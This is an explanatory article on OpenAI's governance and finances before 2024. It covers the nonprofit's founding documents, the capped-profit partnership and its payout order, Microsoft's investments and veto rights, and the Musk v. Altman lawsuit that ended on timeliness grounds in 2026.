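# OpenAI's Structure Before 2024: From Nonprofit to Capped-Profit Company

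## Why did OpenAI start as a nonprofit, and was it bound to stay one?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Four people founded it in December 2015: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, a software engineer; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher. They set it up as a charity, a nonprofit Delaware corporation called OpenAI, Inc. In March 2019 the nonprofit added a for-profit partnership beneath it, OpenAI LP, with a fixed cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership and its successors, while Microsoft supplied most of the money. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure by turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public aim.

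OpenAI's founding documents permanently dedicated the nonprofit's property to a public purpose, but they did not stop it from owning a business or require OpenAI's research to stay inside the charity. Musk has argued that his co-founders separately promised him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He sued them over it, and in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, so the trial court never decided whether they had made that promise.

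### What makes a charity different

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may charge for its work, run a surplus and pay good salaries, but nobody can collect dividends from it or sell it and keep the proceeds. To be exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, it must also pursue charitable, educational or similar ends and not distribute its earnings to insiders. Donors can then deduct their gifts from their taxable income, which is a good part of the form's appeal.

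Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, who answer to its shareholders, a charity's directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. The state attorney general can enforce that duty in court on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general oversaw OpenAI because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and California's did because it operates there.

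Private people can rarely sue to enforce a charity's obligations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the state's main exception to *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, partly because attorneys general cannot practicably handle all enforcement themselves. Whether a donor has such an interest became one of the main disputes between Musk and OpenAI.

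A charity may own a business. Museums own gift shops, and universities own companies that license their patents. The charity must put its share of the profit toward its purpose, and it may not transfer property to private investors for less than its value.

### The founders' reasons and the papers they filed

The founders' early messages, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted, show that they worried about who would own the technology. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most of the work people do. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world." A charity addressed their worry about ownership because it has no owner who could take the gains.

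OpenAI gave another reason when it registered with California's attorney general, saying it wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In a May 2025 letter to the same office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the founders chose the nonprofit form to gather private resources "bound by strong commitments to the public good." OpenAI was then defending a plan to restructure, so the letter would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what the founders wrote in 2015.

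The nonprofit's short certificate of incorporation was filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and a copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the package sent to California. Under its purpose clause, the nonprofit exists to provide "funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The clause does not mention AGI. The public is to benefit from the resulting technology, which the nonprofit "will seek to open source" (publish for anyone to use and change) for the public's good "when applicable." The qualifiers "seek to" and "when applicable" leave the directors a great deal of discretion.

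The wording on money is much firmer. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person," and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the stated purposes. No part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit closes, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

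So OpenAI, Inc. had to remain a charity, but no clause in its certificate requires the laboratory, its staff and its inventions to always remain part of that charity. The certificate also permits any lawful activity open to a Delaware nonprofit that furthers its purposes, including owning a company.

Nor was the purpose clause beyond amendment. In April 2020, a year after the partnership began, the nonprofit filed a new version, and OpenAI (2025) quoted both wordings in the motion for summary judgment that it filed against Musk in October 2025:

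| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Sharing the technology | The corporation "will seek to open source" it when applicable | The corporation "will seek to distribute it" when applicable |

The nonprofit could have met the 2015 purpose by giving research grants. The 2020 purpose is an outcome for the whole world, which is more ambitious and harder to hold anyone to. The change from "open source" to "distribute" matters more in practice, because selling access to a model is a way of distributing it. Five months later, Musk publicly complained about Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3, one of OpenAI's language models.

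The amendment left the ban on private gain in place. Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to the later restructuring, quoted the ban alongside the new purpose in *An Open Letter*. The coalition also noted that building AGI is not OpenAI's charitable purpose, even though OpenAI is trying to build it. The directors' duty is to see that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

It is less certain that the amendment changed the terms on money and inventions the nonprofit already held. In its own motion, OpenAI cites *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), in which California's supreme court treated all of a charitable corporation's assets as held in trust for the purposes in its articles. One could therefore argue that property received before April 2020 stayed subject to the 2015 wording, including its soft commitment to open source. The trial ended before this question became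 relevant.

The mission statements in OpenAI's annual tax returns changed in the same direction, as a year-by-year comparison by Fortune (2026) shows. An early version said OpenAI wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way," but that sentence was gone by the 2020 return. The phrase about being unconstrained by financial return was still there in 2021, two years after OpenAI began taking investors' money.

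### Who chose the directors

The registration package also contains the nonprofit's bylaws, which took effect on January 4, 2016. Under the bylaws, all directors were members for as long as they served on the board, and there were no other members. The members had the exclusive right to elect directors, to remove them "with or without cause," and to amend the bylaws. The directors therefore elected and removed one another, whereas some nonprofits have outside members who elect the board. Donors, employees and investors had no vote unless they were directors.

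Members could act in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, if enough of them signed to carry the vote. A bare majority could therefore remove a colleague without warning. Board decisions, by contrast, required either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice or every director's written consent. The board could dismiss the chief executive, or any other officer, at will.

Article Seventh of the certificate provides that the corporation "shall not have any members," which contradicts the bylaws. The conflict may never have made a practical difference, because nobody outside the board had a vote under either document.

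The bylaws allowed at most seven directors. When OpenAI registered in August 2017, it listed three: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, its president. By 2019 the board had eight, so the members had presumably amended the bylaws. The 2017 version is good evidence of how the founders designed the board, but it may no longer have been in force when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023.

### The money ran short

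OpenAI announced at its founding that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI said in the 2025 motion that this announcement followed a proposal from Musk. The nonprofit's tax filings show contributions of about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020, roughly 13% of the announced amount.

Musk gave about $38 million, more than a quarter of that total. This included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent, with the rent payments continuing until September 2020. Little of the cash went directly from him to OpenAI. At first he gave to YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, which the Internal Revenue Service granted in November 2016. After that he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is a charity that takes legal ownership of a gift and gives the donor a tax deduction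 immediately, then passes the money on later. The donor can advise the fund on where the money goes, but the fund is free to ignore the advice.

In 2017 the founders came to believe that building AGI would take far more capital than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. Altman and Brockman later said that Musk wanted control of the company. Musk also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow." In his private notes that September, Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics," and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

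The talks broke down on September 20, 2017. Musk wrote to the others that they should either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, reported that Brockman would also like to continue with it.

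Brockman's notes from November 2017 are more awkward for OpenAI than any other document in the case. After a discussion with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp," meaning a benefit corporation, a kind of for-profit company. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." After a meeting with Musk, he added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt." A few days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions." Yet in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

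Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Within weeks, Altman was describing plans for a commercial venture to Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in his reply whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the plans.

That April OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that it still cites. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. It pledged that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and warned that it expected to need substantial resources, but it did not pledge to remain a nonprofit. Such a charter has no legal force of its own, but two years later the directors gave the mission legal force by writing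 it into the certificate.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed in federal court on August 5. His 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders included breach of charitable trust, the important one for this history. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable use and the recipient accepts it for that use. Musk said the terms of his gifts were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

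In December 2024 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block the planned restructuring until trial. She refused early in 2025, because whether anyone had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up," as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. But she thought the public interest was serious enough to offer him an early trial on that claim.

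In an October 2025 motion contesting the claim, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the cash gifts came from Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, not from Musk, who had given up control of the money in exchange for his tax deductions. They also argued that the gifts carried no conditions. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations, and the only restrictions Musk's lawyers could name were those already in the certificate, the Charter and other public statements. Every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's stated purposes, and in OpenAI's view the attorney general is responsible for enforcing those. California's attorney general had already turned down Musk's application to sue in the state's name.

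OpenAI called Altman's enthusiasm in the 2017 emails an expression of "present feeling." Its lawyers added that Musk had stopped most of his funding in August 2017, a month before he received the assurances he said he had relied on.

Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in January 2026. The two sides had disagreed about *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which a California court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded. The gift's terms required the money to go to another medical school if UCLA broke them. OpenAI argued that the donor could sue because of that clause, which Musk's gifts lacked. Gonzalez Rogers read the case to mean that donors can enforce the trusts they create. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she also held that Musk had not lost his right to sue by giving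 through an intermediary, since the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts with fewer people to enforce them.

At that stage, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the party opposing the motion and decide only whether there is a question for a jury, so she did not find that Musk was right.

The evidence that OpenAI made a binding promise to stay a nonprofit looks thin. No document records the two terms that Musk described. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption discloses no agreement with him, and under the bylaws the nonprofit kept "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless its board resolved otherwise. Brockman's notes point the other way, but they chiefly show that he doubted an assurance while Musk was being given it. That is stronger evidence of bad faith than of a promise, made in exchange for money, to keep OpenAI a nonprofit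 forever.

The outcome of the three-week trial depended instead on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue, so his claims would fail if he had known, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 5, 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the partnership on August 31, 2018, but Musk did not read them in full and did not reply. In March 2019 Altman sent him the draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company. After the press reported the news, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

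According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk responded that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment removed the limits on profit. Gonzalez Rogers had noted in January that there was no evidence that Altman had told Musk either how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its assets into the for-profit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI before the jury to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla and left it for dead when they refused.

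On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find for OpenAI on the first question of the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reported that they found Musk had known of OpenAI's conduct before the cutoff date. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", but it concerned when Musk knew, and the jury made no finding on whether there was a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken it.

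The dismissal applied to one donor's claims and did not change the certificate, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California could still enforce. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that, as of May 26, 2026, his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims.

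## How did the capped-profit partnership work?

The capped-profit partnership let OpenAI sell claims on its future profits without selling control of the business. Investors and employees could collect profits up to an agreed dollar limit. The nonprofit's board ran the business through a company the nonprofit owned. The nonprofit was to receive whatever remained after OpenAI paid the capped claims. By 2023 those claims added up to about $275 billion, so the nonprofit would gain much only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

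OpenAI announced the partnership on March 11, 2019. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Sutskever wrote in a Reddit comment, quoted by TechCrunch, that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment." Unlike the charity, the partnership could offer investors and recruits something close to startup equity.

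Most of the staff moved to the partnership, which had around 100 employees, while the nonprofit kept its educational programs and hosted policy work. OpenAI was not planning commercial products yet and hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI." The first investors were therefore buying a share of future profits before OpenAI had a business to produce them.

### Who ran each company, and who could profit from it

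A limited partnership has a general partner, which manages the business and is liable for its debts, and limited partners, who put in money and mostly stay out of management. OpenAI's general partner was OpenAI GP, LLC, which the nonprofit owned outright. The legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, traced the nonprofit's control from there down to an operating company in which Microsoft held a minority interest:

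| Company | Who ran it | Who had a claim on its profits |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit (OpenAI, Inc.) | Its own board | Nobody |
| OpenAI GP, LLC | The nonprofit, as its owner | The nonprofit |
| The partnership (OpenAI LP) | OpenAI GP, as general partner | Investors and employees up to their caps; the nonprofit for a capped claim of its own and the residual |
| The operating company (OpenAI LLC) | OpenAI GP, as manager | The partnership, as majority owner, and Microsoft, as minority owner |

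The nonprofit controlled the operating company because that company's manager answered to the nonprofit's board, and this would have been true even if the nonprofit had been due only 1% of the profits. Microsoft had a very large claim on the profits but no board seat. The limited partners had some say, because certain major decisions needed the approval of a majority of them, weighted by how much money each had contributed. GeekWire found in the court exhibits that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money.

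Employees had claims on the profits but almost no power. By 2023 they held their interests through another company, Aestas, LLC, which OpenAI GP also managed. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an employee's units normally vested over four years, and OpenAI GP decided how many the employee could sell, when, and at what price. Departing employees who did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost all their units, including vested ones.

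Altman signed that agreement as chief executive of OpenAI GP, and signed again on behalf of the company's members. In practice, the nonprofit exercised its control through the chief executive its board was supposed to supervise, and the board's real power over him was its ability to dismiss him.

### The safeguards in the paperwork

OpenAI printed the most important terms in large purple boxes at the front of its investor and employee paperwork. The partnership's main duty was to advance the aims of the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles. Everyone who signed agreed that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

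This protected the directors from investors. Investors in an ordinary company can complain, and sometimes sue, if its managers give up profit for another goal. OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that its managers could do this. The Aestas agreement opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and is free to spend all its cash on research. OpenAI also wrote in 2019 that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, even if investors received nothing.

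But people who are allowed to put the mission first may still not do so. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz stress that the arrangement relied on the directors to carry out their duties to the charity, and that without this "even the most carefully thought-out structures are for naught."

The operating company's agreement also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation," because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. An investor who had read this warning could hardly claim later to have been promised a return. But the money was still an investment, and the warning did not limit returns. The first investors could collect up to 100 times what they had put in.

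Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, which meant three at most on a board of eight. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI expressly said included decisions about paying investors and employees.

The voting rule was probably more useful, since it kept directors from voting themselves a payout. But both rules covered only stakes in the partnership, and a director can have other reasons to favor investors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it counted the foundation's investment as his stake.

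### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

A charity must tell the Internal Revenue Service if it puts assets into a venture with a taxable business. OpenAI's nonprofit reported doing so in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020. It also reported that it had not followed a written policy for evaluating such ventures and protecting its tax exemption. An explanatory note, which Siviq reproduces, confirms that the nonprofit "contributed assets" to the partnership.

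In place of a policy, the nonprofit described what it had done to protect its exemption. OpenAI listed the steps in the 2021 return:

- It controlled the partnership through the general partner.
- The partnership agreement gave the charity's purposes priority over maximizing profit.
- The partnership could not do anything that would endanger the exemption.
- Any contract between the partnership and the nonprofit had to be on market terms or better for the nonprofit.

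The nonprofit also reported the partnership's research as its own. Its list of accomplishments for 2020 includes GPT-3, which the nonprofit said it had achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." The balance sheet in the same return does not indicate what that control might be worth. It lists total assets of $21.4 million, nearly all cash, and no investments.

OpenAI counted the nonprofit's intellectual property as a $60.8 million investment in the partnership, according to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Donors had given the nonprofit more than twice that amount by 2020.

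### What the caps came to in dollars

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance, set as a multiple of the sum invested. The resulting dollar limit, called the target redemption amount, was the most that investor could ever receive. The first round's cap was 100x, so an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion.

A trial exhibit, reported in The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, lists five early investors. Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation put in $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a Y Combinator fund $10 million, and a trust of Gmail creator Paul Buchheit $3 million. Michigan's target was $2 billion, the most it could collect under the partnership's terms, though some news outlets reported this as the stake's current value. At 100 times their investment, the five investors together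 could have received $13.3 billion.

OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and when it invested in July 2019, OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2019) what Microsoft's cap was. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft set a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion.

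| Holder of the claim | Contribution | Target | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100x |
| The nonprofit (intellectual property) | $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft (investments through early 2023) | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7x |
| All claims under the 2023 agreement | | $275 billion | |

The cap multiples fell steeply, but the investments grew much faster than the multiples shrank, so a lower cap could still leave less for the nonprofit. Microsoft's 7x cap put almost seven times as many dollars ahead of the nonprofit's remaining share as the five early investors' 100x cap.

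Schizer objected that the nonprofit's target was only about 2.2% of the total, while Microsoft's was 15 times larger, and asked, "Is Microsoft's contribution really [15 times] more important?" The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the residual, which was supposed to be the nonprofit's main reward. But it does show how little the nonprofit would receive if OpenAI were very successful but didn't earn enough to leave a residual.

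### Who got paid first

Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described the order of payment after Microsoft's January 2023 investment, based on documents that Fortune had seen:

1. The first investors recover the money they put in.
2. Microsoft receives 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft receives 49% until it has earned $92 billion, while other investors and employees receive 49% until they have earned about $150 billion.
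4. Once they reach their caps, their shares of the profit go to the nonprofit.

The remaining 2% in the third stage was probably the nonprofit's capped claim, since it matches Schizer's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) reported that Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft, which fits the first stage.

For Microsoft to recover its $13 billion from a 75% share of profits, OpenAI would have needed to distribute about $17 billion. OpenAI was far from making that much. In 2022 it had projected revenue of just under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million.

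Kahn's caps for Microsoft and the other holders add up to $242 billion. The $275 billion figure given at trial covers every claim, including the nonprofit's own, so it is the better measure of when the residual would begin. The residual would have been zero if OpenAI had paid out $275 billion in total, $225 billion if it had paid out $500 billion, and $725 billion if it had paid out $1 trillion.

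Those figures assume fixed targets, but the targets were going to rise. Microsoft's was to increase with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it in full. If the 20% compounds, $92 billion becomes about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four, before inflation. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out in court that the target would more than double in less than four years, which he called "not bad." Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that Molo should write down "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'", because Microsoft could have lost everything.

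Schizer testified that other investors' targets would also grow by 20% a year, reducing the residual left for the nonprofit. If every claim grew at that rate, the $275 billion would become $570 billion after four increases. A total payout of $1 trillion would then leave the nonprofit $430 billion instead of $725 billion.

There is a reasonable case for some increase, because a fixed dollar cap is worth less each year that OpenAI reinvests its cash, which gives investors a reason to press for early payouts. But 20% is far more than needed to match inflation, which the agreement covered separately. OpenAI was also losing money, so it had no profits to pay down the claims before they grew.

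### Was the cap too high to matter?

Many people doubted from the start that the cap would limit profits much. On the day OpenAI announced the structure, TechCrunch wrote that one could see why some people thought it was "'limited' in name only," and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, raised similar doubts in an internal email on July 14, 2019, shortly before Microsoft announced its first investment. In the email, quoted by GeekWire, she wrote that the cap was "actually larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic." Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not limit.

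Hood had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since she was writing privately to colleagues who wanted to make the investment. Her comparison also shows that the cap would have made little difference if OpenAI had become a good software company worth $10 billion. Its investors would have kept about as much as in any other startup, and the nonprofit would have received no residual.

In the announcement, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. On that view, the cap was meant for the case in which a single company builds AGI and earns more than any company before it. It did not need to affect a more ordinary success. One hundred times the 2023 claims would be $27.5 trillion, roughly U.S. GDP that year, and about 99% of it would have gone to the nonprofit.

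These positions are compatible because Hood was describing the likely outcomes for a business, while OpenAI was describing one that most investors in 2019 would have thought very unlikely. The cap protected the public against that one extreme outcome and arguably offered it little else.

OpenAI's later valuation makes the cap look easier to reach than its critics expected. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. If someone had bought all of it at that price under the 2023 terms, holders of capped claims would have received $275 billion, or $396 billion after two 20% increases in the cap. In either case, more than half of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. This rough illustration ignores inflation adjustments and everyone who invested after early 2023, and the investors in 2026 were buying stock with no cap.

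The cap's greater weakness was that OpenAI and its investors could change it. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation bans private gain but doesn't limit an investor's return, so the caps existed only in contracts. OpenAI warned in the announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes." Alex Irpan, an AI researcher broadly sympathetic to OpenAI's plan, asked the next day in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, "How do we know the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on?" He did not publish the post widely until later.

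By 2023 OpenAI had agreed to raise the profit cap by 20% a year. If the increases applied to the first investors too, their 100x cap would have passed 1,000x in 2037. Directors without financial stakes were supposed to guard against changes that were too generous to investors, and charity law forbade them to transfer the nonprofit's property for less than it was worth. But OpenAI continued to need money, and each funding round gave investors another chance to ask for better terms.

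In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, which removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit exchanged its right to the profits above the caps for a stake of about 26%. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, which the two companies valued at about $135 billion.

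## What did Microsoft get for its money?

Between July 2019 and January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. In return it received a capped claim on profits, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, a license to sell products built on OpenAI's models, and the power to block changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had no say over who ran the company. The license excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

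### From sponsor to investor

Amazon supplied OpenAI's computing at first, under a deal that gave the lab $50 million worth of computing for $10 million. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman negotiated what he called a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, Microsoft's staff hoped the publicity would create a "halo effect" for Azure, the company's cloud computing service, and hoped to take a well-known customer from Amazon.

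In 2017 OpenAI was training software to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, and it later wrote that this work showed it would need far more computing than it had imagined. Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. In August, Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter," and OpenAI went to Google instead.

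Microsoft's executives were no keener in January 2018. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs," the chips used to train AI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Scott mainly worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure.

In March, Altman told Microsoft about his plan for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and services. Scott asked in an email whether the big donors knew, and added that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." Musk later used the email to support his claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust. Scott's guess about the donors' intentions is close to what Musk says his own were, but nothing in the email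 suggests that anyone had told Scott of conditions on the gifts.

Fifteen months later, Scott was arguing for a far larger deal. He wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" after looking into Google's lead over Microsoft in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Hood to explain why he wanted to invest. Like OpenAI's founders, Microsoft now wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI.

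### The three investments

The January 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the main terms of each investment:

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Most Microsoft could receive | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion, before annual increases |
| Multiple | 20x | 6x | 6x |
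| Computing | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes the only cloud supplier | More supercomputing capacity | More supercomputing capacity |
| License | Exclusive right to sell one model for one year | Broader rights | Broader rights again |

The three limits add up to Microsoft's $92 billion target.

Much of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing power. Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that most of the first $1 billion would be spent on computing, and SiliconANGLE (2019) noted that the contract would eventually make Microsoft OpenAI's only supplier. Two people familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune (2023) that much of its value would again take the form of Azure computing. Microsoft was therefore investing in a company that had to become one of its largest customers. But Nadella testified that Microsoft also spent heavily beyond the $13 billion to support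 OpenAI's work.

The companies kept the 2021 investment quiet until January 2023, so for 22 months the public knew about only $1 billion of the $3 billion Microsoft had agreed to invest. During negotiations for the 2021 investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can."

In February 2022 Altman sent Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk," the legal risk a charity runs when its activities enrich private parties. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time. When it announced the $10 billion deal, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it remained a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit. The money went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced the partnership as the company in which investors held their claims.

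### The veto over "Major Decisions"

Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, examined the contracts when it investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

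Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights." That is a fair description of its position on the board, but Microsoft did have a say in the partnership. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, lists approval rights over "Major Decisions." These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The approval rule gave Microsoft a veto:

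1. OpenAI GP made ordinary decisions alone.
2. For a major decision, it also needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed more than half the money.
3. If Microsoft, with its 85%, refused, all the other limited partners together could supply only 15%.

Microsoft's approval was also enough by itself, so the other investors' votes made no difference. But Microsoft could not impose a restructuring, because OpenAI GP had to choose one before the limited partners could approve it.

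Microsoft also could not use its 85% to choose the chief executive. The nonprofit's board made that choice without needing a vote of the limited partners, so a director who wanted to replace Altman needed only the votes of other directors.

Investors often get vetoes of this kind, and the CMA described Microsoft's rights under the 2023 agreement as typical protections for a financial investor. The vetoes mattered more at OpenAI because its structure was supposed to protect the mission. For example, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, but it could no longer merge the partnership without Microsoft's consent. The board could still have stopped competing with the other organization and helped it, which is closer than a merger to what OpenAI promised in its Charter.

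The veto proved valuable in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the conversion. A large investment led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, so OpenAI had to reach terms with Microsoft first. They agreed on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which later investments diluted to about 27%.

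### One supplier of computing

Microsoft's exclusive cloud arrangement covered the nonprofit as well as the partnership. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to buy the supercomputers Microsoft built for it and host all its models and services on Azure. The directors could reject Microsoft's advice, but they could not move OpenAI's business to another cloud company without Microsoft's permission. Any decision that angered Microsoft risked the computing power OpenAI needed to train its next model and run the ones it was selling.

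The CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which might make OpenAI less inclined to act independently. It also found that Microsoft's position had affected OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds. The regulator removed most of its examples from the published decision for commercial confidentiality, so it is hard to judge how often Microsoft used this power.

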